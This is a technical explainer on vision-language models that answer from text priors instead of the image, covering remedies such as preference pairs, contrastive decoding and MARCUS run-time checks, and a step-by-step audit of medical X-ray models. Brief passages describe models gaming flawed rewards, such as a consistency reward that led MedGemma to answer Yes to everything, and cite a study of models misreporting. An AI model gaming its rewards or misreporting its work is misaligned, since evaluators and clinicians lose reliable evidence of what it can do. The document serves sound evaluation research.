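The most direct remedy is to train on questions that a model cannot answer from the text alone. Suppose 95% of the bananas in a training set are yellow and the rest are green. A model that predicts a banana's color from these proportions alone has an average loss of 0.20 (with natural logarithms), so using the image can reduce the loss by at most 0.20. If half the bananas are green, using the image can reduce it by up to 0.69.

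To reduce reliance on text, VQA v2 paired each question with two images that have different answers, but some imbalance in the answers remained. *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* (Teney, Kafle and colleagues, 2020) tested random guessing, with each answer drawn in proportion to how often it followed the question's opening words in the training data. This scored 65.6% on VQA v2's yes-or-no questions. Part of that score comes from VQA's scoring rule, which can give full credit for both Yes and No when the people who answered the question disagreed.

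Training on Zhao and colleagues' mismatched scans may help explain why Neuro-VL resisted wrong diagnoses better than GPT-5.4, but its training on nearly a million brain and head scans may also have contributed.

Balancing can also distort a medical model's estimate of how common a finding is. If 10% of patients have the finding, the odds that a patient has it are 1 to 9 before the scan. A model trained on equal numbers of patients with and without the finding learns odds of 1 to 1. Its odds after the scan will be nine times too high unless the developers correct for this.

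### Preference pairs that differ only in the image

Preference training usually shows a model two answers to the same prompt and makes the better one more probable relative to the worse one. Both answers come with the same image, so the model can often learn which is better from the text alone. The image-based version keeps the question Q and the answer a fixed and changes the image. One image, V, supports the answer and the other, V′, does not. The loss for a pair is

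loss = −log σ(β[s(V) − s(V′)]), with s(V) = log p_new(a | Q, V) − log p_old(a | Q, V).

Here p_old and p_new are the model's probabilities before and during this training, β is a positive constant, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z). If training makes the answer more probable by the same factor with both images, the two s terms cancel and the loss stays at 0.69. Learning that bananas are usually yellow therefore does not reduce the loss.

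However, the loss depends only on how the correct answer's probability with the right image compares with its probability with the wrong one. Suppose the model initially gives the correct answer a probability of 0.6 with either image. If training lowers this to 0.5 with the right image and 0.1 with the wrong one, the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.18 (with β = 1), even though the model has become less likely to answer correctly. Developers can prevent this by adding a term to the loss that keeps the correct answer probable with the right image.

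If V′ is always a gray or noisy image, the model can learn to recognize damaged images without getting better at reading intact ones. Using another patient's X-ray with the opposite label avoids this problem.

### Rewards that depend on the image

Developers can use pair scoring to make the reward in reinforcement learning depend on the image. The model earns a point only if it answers correctly both for an X-ray with the finding and for one without it, so it earns nothing by always answering Yes.

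Simpler rewards have flaws. Rewarding a model whenever its answer changes between the two images would give it full marks even if both answers were wrong. Penalizing any answer it would also give without the image would punish many correct ones, such as "No" when asked whether an X-ray without a fracture shows one.

Another limit of the paired reward is that GRPO learns nothing from a pair if no response gets both images right, since it learns from differences in reward within a group of responses. Ye and colleagues did not need a new reward because they used plots on which the same question had different answers.

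### Contrastive decoding

Contrastive decoding needs no further training, because it changes only how the model chooses each word. *Mitigating Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models through Visual Contrastive Decoding* (2023) introduced a version that runs the model twice at each step, once with the original image V and once with a noisy copy V′. Each run gives every possible next word y a score, called a logit. The method combines the two scores:

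new score(y) = (1 + α) × logit(y | Q, V) − α × logit(y | Q, V′).

*MAD* (2026) explains that a word based on the image should score much lower when the image is degraded, whereas a word based on the language prior should score about the same. Subtracting the degraded-image score therefore penalizes words that don't depend on the image. A larger α penalizes them more, and α = 0 leaves the model's scores unchanged. *CONCOR* (2026), a benchmark for these methods, also includes a variant that keeps the image and disturbs the instruction instead.

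Here is a constructed example for a picture of a blue banana, with α = 1:

| | Yellow | Blue |
|---|---|---|
| Score with the original image | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| Score with the noisy image | 2.0 | 0.0 |
| New score | 2.0 | 3.0 |

The model would have answered "yellow" but now answers "blue". In general, if the wrong answer leads by d with the original image and by d′ with the noisy one, its new lead is (1 + α)d − αd′. With α = 1, the correct answer wins only if d′ is more than twice d. *Alleviating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models through Hallucination-Induced Optimization* (2024) gives the looser condition that d′ must be greater than d for a related method. In the formula above, that is enough only when α is very large.

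The formula does not depend on which answer is correct. A dim photograph of a yellow banana could produce the same scores, and the method would then turn a correct answer into a wrong one. Noise can also leave much of the picture readable, as Lan and colleagues found, and the subtraction then removes visual evidence along with the prior.

*Beyond Logits*, a 2026 paper on attention-based decoding, points out that subtraction can also make the text less natural, because the run with the degraded image gives high scores to ordinary words such as "the" and "of" too. *First Logit Boosting* (2026) adds that running the model twice at each step is inefficient. In its tests, three contrastive methods did not stop the image's influence from fading over long answers.

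A more basic objection is that the method may not reduce hallucinations at all. *The Mirage of Performance Gains* (Yin, Si and Wang, 2025) attributes the method's gains on POPE, the set of yes-or-no questions about objects, mainly to two side effects.

A method meant to reduce reliance on text may improve accuracy just by shifting answers in one direction. Suppose a model says Yes too rarely on a test where half the correct answers are Yes. Raising the score for Yes on every image could improve its accuracy even if the model uses the images no better than before.

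The other side effect comes from a rule that discards words whose probability with the original image is too low. Suppose the cutoff is a tenth of the top word's probability. If Yes has a probability of 95% and No has 5%, the rule discards No and the model always answers Yes. Without the rule, a model that samples from its probabilities would answer No about once in 20 tries. Contrastive decoding therefore appears to improve on sampling, but the gain comes from always choosing the most probable answer.

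Yin and colleagues built sham methods to illustrate these effects, compared them with contrastive decoding, and concluded that its gains had nothing to do with reducing hallucinations. Their evidence is about POPE, so contrastive decoding could still help with longer descriptions, but a test of that would need to include similar sham methods.

### Comparing answers at run time

A run-time check leaves the model unchanged and examines its answers. A missing image is the easiest failure to catch, because ordinary software can confirm that the file arrived. Relying on the model to report the problem is less safe. Asadi and colleagues found that models reported a missing image more often in chat apps than through programming interfaces, but adding a line such as "Number of attachments: 1" seemed to remove this protection.

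In a companion study, they and other researchers built MARCUS, a system for diagnosing heart disease. It has three expert models, one each for ECGs, heart ultrasound and cardiac MRI, and a coordinating program that sends them questions. The project page, AshleyLab's *MARCUS* (2026), describes how the coordinator checks an answer:

1. Reword the question three times and compare the expert's answers.
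2. Ask the question without the image, and flag the answer if the expert responds with similar content and confidence.
3. Calculate a confidence score from the agreement between wordings and the difference the image made. If the score is low, refuse to answer or add a warning.

Asadi and colleagues report that this reduced the system's mirage rate to zero while preserving its accuracy. The expert models on their own still had mirage rates similar to those of leading models, so the improvement came from the check.

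The 0% mirage rate is less impressive given how the project measures it. According to the *MARCUS Evaluation Framework*, an answer counts as a mirage only if the model reports a finding with the image, reports it again without the image, and the patient does not have it. The check suppresses answers that are similar with and without the image, and only those answers can count as mirages. The document describes the 0% rate as "by design". A system that refused every question would also score zero. The rates listed for other models, such as about 38% for GPT-5 and 35% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, are a useful comparison only if those models get the same check.

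The measure also doesn't count missed diseases or correct answers based on the text. If a heart is normal and the expert says so both with and without the recording, the check may suppress a correct answer. An evaluator needs to know how many correct answers the check blocks, as well as how many false findings. The sample command for the mirage test appears to contact the ECG expert directly, so anyone repeating the test should make sure answers pass through the coordinator.

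MARCUS's accuracy needs a blind test too. The correct choice is "None of the other options" in about half of the ultrasound questions and two thirds of the MRI questions. In the two examples given, this option appears only where it is correct. If that is true throughout, a program that chose it whenever it appeared and otherwise guessed among four options would score about 62% on ultrasound and 75% on MRI without any images. The experts scored 67% to 86% on ultrasound and 85% to 88% on MRI. But AshleyLab added these questions to an original set, and the published scores may not include them.

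### How remedies passed VQA-CP without curing the fault

By 2020, the best published method had reached 52% on VQA-CP, compared with 39% for an ordinary model. Teney and colleagues found that almost all of the methods relied on knowledge of how the benchmark was built. For a given type of question, answers that are common in training tend to be rare in the test, and vice versa. A method can therefore do well on yes-or-no questions just by favoring the answer that was less common in training.

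To demonstrate this, they tested some deliberately crude methods. One guesses at random using reversed training frequencies, so answers that were rare in training become likely. Another gives an ordinary model's second choice instead of its first.

A third method is closer to the published remedies and resembles later image-based preference training. It adds copies of the training questions paired with random images and trains the model to give the original answers a low probability for those copies. A weight, λ, sets how much the copies count in training. The table gives accuracy in percent, where "other" means questions whose answer is not Yes, No or a number.

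| Method | VQA-CP, all | VQA-CP, yes-or-no | VQA-CP, other | Held-out training questions | After retraining on VQA v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 38.8 | 43.0 | 44.0 | 64.7 | 59.9 |
| Reversed random guesses | 31.8 | 83.3 | 0.0 | 24.4 | 27.5 |
| Second choice | 40.6 | 82.4 | 22.3 | 30.9 | 31.8 |
| Random images, λ = 5 | 51.2 | 75.1 | 46.0 | 59.3 | 59.2 |
| Random images, λ = 12 | 55.4 | 83.9 | 44.2 | 54.2 | 57.2 |

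On yes-or-no questions, the best published method in the comparison scored 73%. Reversed guessing beat that without using the image or anything after the question's opening words. Random-image training with a weight of λ = 12 had the highest overall score, almost 17 points above the ordinary model. But it gained only 0.2 points on the "other" questions, where reversing frequencies helps little, and lost more than 10 on held-out questions from the training set. The lower weight may have produced a small real improvement, since it gained 2 points on "other" questions and lost less on the held-out questions.

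Two common practices had hidden the problem. VQA-CP has no official validation set, so most researchers tuned their methods on the test questions. They also checked performance on ordinary questions by retraining the model on VQA v2, where Yes and No are about equally common and reversing them changes little. With λ = 12, the model loses less than 3 points on this check.

Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020), in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, examined two remedies, HINT and SCR, which train a model to base its answers on the parts of an image that people consider relevant. HINT raised accuracy on VQA-CP from 40.1% to 48.2%, and SCR raised it to 49.1%. Training with irrelevant regions instead gave 48.0% and 49.2%, and random regions worked just as well.

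The gain therefore did not come from the relevant regions. Shrestha and colleagues attribute it to regularization: the extra training goal stopped the model from fitting the training answers so closely. A looser fit helps when the test reverses those answers. Accuracy on the training questions fell from 84.0% to 73.9% for HINT and 75.9% for SCR, and both lost about 3 points on VQA v2. A model trained with a simple penalty that pushed the scores of all answers toward zero, applied to just 1% of the training data, reached 48.9% on VQA-CP.

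The real regions made the models somewhat better at finding relevant parts of the image than the irrelevant or random regions did. But only 30% of HINT's correct answers and 20% of SCR's depended most on one of the three most relevant regions.

### Judging a remedy

Evaluators should judge a remedy on a test that its developers did not use for tuning, and should report accuracy, reliance on the input and stability under rewording together for the same trained model, because any one of these can improve while the others get worse. For example, Sadanandan and Behzadan's consistency reward made MedGemma answer Yes to every question, whereas clamping a feature made its answers more stable without making them less dependent on the image.

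Evaluators should also compare the remedy with a sham version that lacks its supposed active ingredient, such as HINT or SCR with random regions. If both versions work equally well, the gain may be real, but the proposed explanation is wrong. Teney and colleagues also recommend tuning the baseline as carefully as the new method, and averaging results over several training runs when the gains are small.

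Input reliance needs particular care because it is usually measured as the difference between two scores. *ECG Mirage* (2026) compares predictions made with a patient's own ECG, with the ECG of a patient who had a different outcome, and with no ECG. A model may do better with an ECG than without one, yet no better with the patient's own ECG than with the other patient's. The gap between those two can also grow just because the model does worse with the other patient's ECG. If a remedy lowers accuracy with the other patient's ECG from 60% to 50% and leaves it at 70% with the patient's own, the gap doubles even though the model is no more accurate with the patient's own ECG.

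## Combining the tests into one audit

Each test leaves open a question that another can help resolve, so an evaluator needs several. It helps to start with the test that needs the fewest resources, because a bad early result can make the more resource-intensive steps unnecessary.

The steps below use one invented example. A benchmark has 1,600 yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays, 80 for each of 20 findings, and every X-ray comes from a different patient. Ten findings are common in the set, and each appears on 60 of its 80 X-rays. The other ten are rare, and each appears on 20 of its 80. Models A and B both answer 80% of the questions correctly, and a hospital wants to know whether either reads X-rays well enough for a trial.

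| Step | Question it answers | Calls per model | Result that ends the audit early |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Fix the decision rule | What would count against the model? | 0 | Nothing would |
| 2. Work out chance and constant-answer scores | What can a program score without any skill? | 0 | The model's known accuracy is no higher |
| 3. Run a text-only control | Does the wording predict the answers? | 1,600, once for all models | The control matches the models, and there are no labels for a swap |
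| 4. Run the model with and without images | What does it answer from the text? | 3,200 | Most output is unusable, or accuracy with images is at chance |
| 5. Swap images with matched labels | Do the answers follow the finding? | 3,200 | Accuracy on the new images is clearly below the limit |
| 6. Repeat and reword | Does wording change the answers? | 3,200 | The flip rate is clearly above the limit |
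| 7. Edit the content | Does the model follow a changed meaning? | 400 | None, as this is the last step |

The full audit takes 10,000 calls per model, plus 1,600 for the control. Lotfinia and colleagues estimate that their swaps and blacked-out regions add a few thousand calls per system.

### Before the first call

An evaluator who chooses a measure after seeing the results can usually find one that favors a preferred model. *Read, Then Shade?* (2026), a study of misreporting by vision-language models, guards against this in its paraphrase test. The researchers froze the written protocol before making any model calls and recorded checksums of the files, which would reveal later edits.

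In the example, a model passes if it meets three conditions, each with its whole 95% interval on the right side of the limit:

- It is right on more than 70% of the replacement X-rays in the swap test.
- Four paraphrases change its answer on fewer than 15% of questions.
- Negating the question costs it less than 10 percentage points.

Always answering Yes scores 50%, because half the correct answers are Yes. But a program that gives the more common answer for each finding scores 75%, only five points below the models' 80%. Balanced accuracy over the whole benchmark is 80% for both models, so it does not show whether either one relies on these common answers. Computing balanced accuracy within each finding and then averaging gives 80% for A and 62% for B. This needs no new model runs, and the lower score is already a warning that B may rely on the more common answers.

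### The two runs without images

A text-only control trained on part of the test set, as in Brown and colleagues' Test-set Stress-Test, learns which findings are common and scores 75%. Accuracy on this benchmark therefore cannot show that a model reads X-rays. The evaluator could repair the benchmark first, perhaps using Zhang and colleagues' question types to choose what to review. Because every X-ray has labels, the evaluator can also go on to the swap.

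In the blind test, Model A answers No to everything and scores 50%. Model B gives the more common answer for each finding and scores 75%. After correcting for the 50% expected by chance, A keeps none of its accuracy and B keeps 83%.

Rejecting B at this point would be a mistake. Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Credit Audit for Multimodal Spatial Reasoning*, point out that two models can respond identically to the original image, a blank image and no image, yet respond differently to an image that shows the opposite spatial relation. They examined correct answers that were no more probable with the original image than with a blank image or no image. In a controlled test, reversing the spatial relation in the image still changed 32% of these answers. The text and the image had supported the same answer, so removing the image did not reveal that the model could use it.

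### The swap

Each question now gets two replacement X-rays, one with the same label and one with the opposite label. The table shows the invented results so far and those of the next step.

| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with the original X-rays | 80% | 80% |
| Accuracy without images | 50% | 75% |
| Correct answers that change, same label | 20% | 8% |
| Correct answers that change, opposite label | 80% | 32% |
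| Accuracy on all replacement X-rays | 80% | 62% |
| Questions with a changed answer, four repeats | 2% | 1% |
| Questions with a changed answer, four paraphrases | 10% | 4% |

The swap specificity premium is 80 − 20 = 60 for A and 32 − 8 = 24 for B. Both models would count as using the image under the rule that Lotfinia and colleagues used. Under the stricter rule here, A passes with an accuracy of 80% ± 1.4 points on the replacements, but B fails with 62% ± 1.1 points, so B's audit can end.

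B uses some information from the X-rays, but it mostly answers according to how common the finding is. B is right 26% of the time when the correct answer is the less common one for that finding. It misses 148 of the 200 X-rays that show a rare finding, while A misses 40.

### Repeats, paraphrases and edits

A model can give different answers to the same input, even at temperature 0, the setting meant to remove random sampling. The rate varies by system and task. Lotfinia and colleagues repeated the same question about the same X-ray in 88 cases. Six of their eight systems answered consistently in all 88, and the other two did so in 87 and 84. In *WatchPoint* (2026), a study of coding agents, 113 of 980 tasks (11.5%) changed between pass and fail when the researchers ran the same model twice at temperature 0.

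Evaluators therefore need to measure a baseline for their own setup, with as many repeats as there are paraphrases, because every extra run is another chance for the answer to change. In the example, the evaluator runs 400 randomly chosen questions four more times each with the original wording and once with each of four paraphrases. Model A changes its answer at least once on 8 questions when the wording stays the same and on 40 when it varies, so wording accounts for most of the changes. The flip rate is 10%, with an interval of about 7% to 13%, so A meets the second condition.

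Rewording a prompt usually changes results more than rerunning it does. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) tested models that score a robot's progress from images. Scores had an average standard deviation of 0.09 when the researchers repeated an instruction and 0.52 when they paraphrased it. Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks*, found that variation from rewording was 11 to 58 times as large as variation from reruns in three tool-using models.

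Model B changes its answer on only 4% of questions when they are reworded, so the worse model would score better on the paraphrase test alone. Sadanandan and Behzadan therefore recommend also testing whether a model relies on the image.

In the last step, the evaluator negates 200 questions and runs each on the original X-ray and the one with the opposite label. Model A answered 128 of these questions correctly on both X-rays in their ordinary form and 120 in their negated form, losing 20 pairs and gaining 12. The net loss is 4 percentage points, with an interval from a gain of 1.5 to a loss of 9.5, so A passes. The evaluator could also add an "unknown" option, which the models Lan and colleagues tested chose for at most 3% of intact images.

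Content edits also need a baseline. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, changed the patient's gender in 919 medical questions, and the model changed 14.9% of its answers. When they paraphrased a sentence instead, it changed 14.1%. The first figure alone would have looked like evidence of gender bias. They recommend comparing an edit with paraphrases that change a similar share of the words, and testing the difference between their effects.

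Model A's answers thus follow the X-ray labels under both ordinary rewording and negation. They could still depend on something that accompanies a finding, such as a medical device. Tests of image use also can't determine whether 80% accuracy is good enough, so the hospital has to decide that itself.

### How many questions

Suppose a swap changes whether the answer is correct on a share d of the questions, and accuracy changes by δ overall. Each question contributes +1, −1 or 0 to the change, so the variance per question is d − δ² and the 95% margin for n independent questions is

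margin = 1.96 × √((d − δ²) / n).

A realistic value for d is 40%. When Zafar and colleagues shuffled the images, the original Qwen model went from right to wrong on 26.8% of questions and from wrong to right on 14%. The table assumes that δ is close to zero. Its last column gives the true change a test would detect 80% of the time, which is 2.8 standard errors.

| Questions | 95% margin | Change detected 80% of the time |
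|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±12.4 points | 17.7 points |
| 400 | ±6.2 points | 8.9 points |
| 1,600 | ±3.1 points | 4.4 points |

Using sixteen times as many questions makes the interval a quarter as wide. Zafar and colleagues found an interval of −12 to 13 points for the original model on PathVQA, which is about the width predicted in the first row.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, calculates that 969 questions are enough to detect a 3-point difference between two models. That example assumes less variation between the models' scores than a d of 40% implies. With d at 40%, detecting the same difference would take about 3,500 questions.

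Repeating the same questions does not replace adding new ones. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) distinguishes noise caused by variation in a model's answers from noise caused by the choice of questions. A model that answers identically every time has no noise of the first kind, but its score of 80% on 1,600 questions still has a margin of error of about 2 points, because another 1,600 questions would give a different score. Averaging several answers per question helps when answers vary a lot. In one of Miller's examples with 198 questions, going from one answer per question to ten lowers the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5.

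Miller also advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise, because this changes the behavior under test. Fixed settings still help isolate the effect of wording, but an evaluator measuring a product's accuracy should use the product's own settings.

### Comparing answers correctly

The evaluator should give two models, or two conditions, the same questions and compare the results question by question. Models A and B both beat the text-only control by 80 questions, or 5 points. A gains 320 questions that the control gets wrong and loses 240 that the control gets right, so its lead has a margin of error of 2.9 points. B gains 104 and loses 24, and its margin of error is only 1.4 points because it mostly gives the same answers as the control. McNemar's test uses these counts to check whether gains and losses differ by more than chance would explain. *Statistical Methods for Multiple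 Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) extends the paired approach to several models on one test.

Results on questions about the same X-ray are not independent, so the evaluator should resample whole patients or images. This means drawing patients at random with replacement, keeping all of each patient's questions and answers together, recomputing the result, and repeating this about 1,000 times. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. Suppose the 1,600 questions had instead asked about 16 findings on each of 100 X-rays, with a correlation of 0.2 between results on the same X-ray. The variance would be 1 + 15 × 0.2 = 4 times as large, which would double the margin from 3.1 points to 6.2. On one reading benchmark, Miller found that allowing for such groups tripled the standard error. Paraphrases of the same question should also be kept together, as Kaplan (2026)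 does in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* by resampling whole questions with all their wordings.

**An audit with many tests needs to correct for their number.** Testing two models on each of 20 findings makes 40 comparisons. If there were no real effects and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one result below p = 0.05 would be 87%. Holm's method compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/40, the next with 0.05/39, and so on, stopping at the first p-value that misses its threshold. The Benjamini-Hochberg method is less strict and limits the expected share of false positives among the results reported as significant. *evalci* (2026), a software library, applies either method to all comparisons, including those an author might prefer to leave out.

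**An audit should report how large an undetected effect could be.** A non-significant result may only mean that the test was too small to detect an effect. Lotfinia and colleagues set a margin of 10 points in advance and called two systems equivalent if the whole 90% interval for their difference lay inside it. By this standard, Qwen3-VL-32B was equivalent to the text-only control on questions that need the X-ray, although it was significantly more accurate, by 7.7 points. Whether a gap of that size matters depends on how the model will be used, so an audit should explain its choice of margin.

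### Judging a claim that a model "understands" images

1. Compare the score with the best constant answer for each type of question, as well as with random guessing.
2. Look for a text-only control and a blind score. Asadi and colleagues want removal tests to become standard. The report should say what replaced the image and what the prompt said about it.
3. Check how many blind runs there were. GPT-6 Astra passed 67 of the 522 tasks of Guo and colleagues at least once in three blind attempts, but almost none every time.
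4. Find out whether anyone swapped in images with a different correct answer, and whether the model's answers changed in the right direction.
5. See whether the flip rate is per question or per paraphrase, and whether the same model also has a swap result.
6. Ask what happened to unusable output. Sadanandan and Behzadan excluded 3.2% to 8.7% of responses, including hedges such as "possibly". Under a shorter prompt, Lotfinia and colleagues' program read No from LLaVA-Med-7B's sentence "The chest No. is a reference number".
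7. Count the independent patients or images behind the main result, and the comparisons behind any significant one.
8. Check whether the authors fixed their measure and threshold before seeing the results.
9. Match the claim to the task. Success on yes-or-no questions about X-rays does not establish that a model can write a reliable report.

| Test | False conclusion it guards against |
|---|---|
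| Chance and constant-answer scores | A high score requires skill |
| Text-only control | The benchmark's questions need the image |
| Blind test | All of the model's accuracy comes from the image |
| Same-label swap | Any changed answer means that the model saw the finding |
| Opposite-label swap | A model that answers well without the image must ignore it |
| Repeated runs | Every changed answer is due to the new wording or image |
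| Paraphrases | The answer to one wording holds for the others |
| Paraphrases combined with swaps | A model with stable answers is using the image |
| Content edits | A model with stable answers has followed the question's meaning |
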